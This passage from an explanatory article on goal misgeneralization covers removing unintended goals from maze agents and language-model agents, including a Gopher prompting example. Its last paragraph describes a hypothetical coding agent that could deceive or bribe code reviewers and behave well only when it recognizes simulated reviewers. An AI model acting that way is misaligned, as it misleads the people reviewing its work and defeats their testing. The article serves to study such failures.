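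Removal would avoid this problem. Mini and colleagues calculated their vectors from pairs of mazes without using rewards. Removal could therefore be useful when developers can construct a situation in which two goals conflict but can't reliably score the agent's behavior there. The experiments on the corner don't yet show that removal would work.

### Language-model agents

The maze results may not transfer to agents built from language models. Developers train these models in several stages, so goals from an early stage might persist, as they did in Brown and Young's agents. But language models have learned far more concepts than a maze agent, which could make an unintended goal either easier to identify or easier for the model to replace with a similar one. The experiments that removed concepts to reduce emergent misalignment used much larger models, but they tested answers to questions,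 not long sequences of actions.

A language model can also pick up an unintended goal from its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Every example had two unknown values that the model had to ask for first. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Ablating the components that produce such questions would probably also stop the model from asking when a value is unknown. Adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt would be a simpler repair to try.

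Other conflicts are harder to include in training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that aims to get people to accept its changes to software, when its developers want it to write useful changes. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as writing useful code is the best way to win acceptance. They conflict if the agent becomes able to deceive or bribe the reviewers, and developers can't safely let it practise that on real people. They could use simulated reviewers, but a capable agent might recognize the simulation and behave well only there. A method that directly removed the unintended goal would be most valuable in this situation, where developers would also have the least opportunity to check that it had worked.
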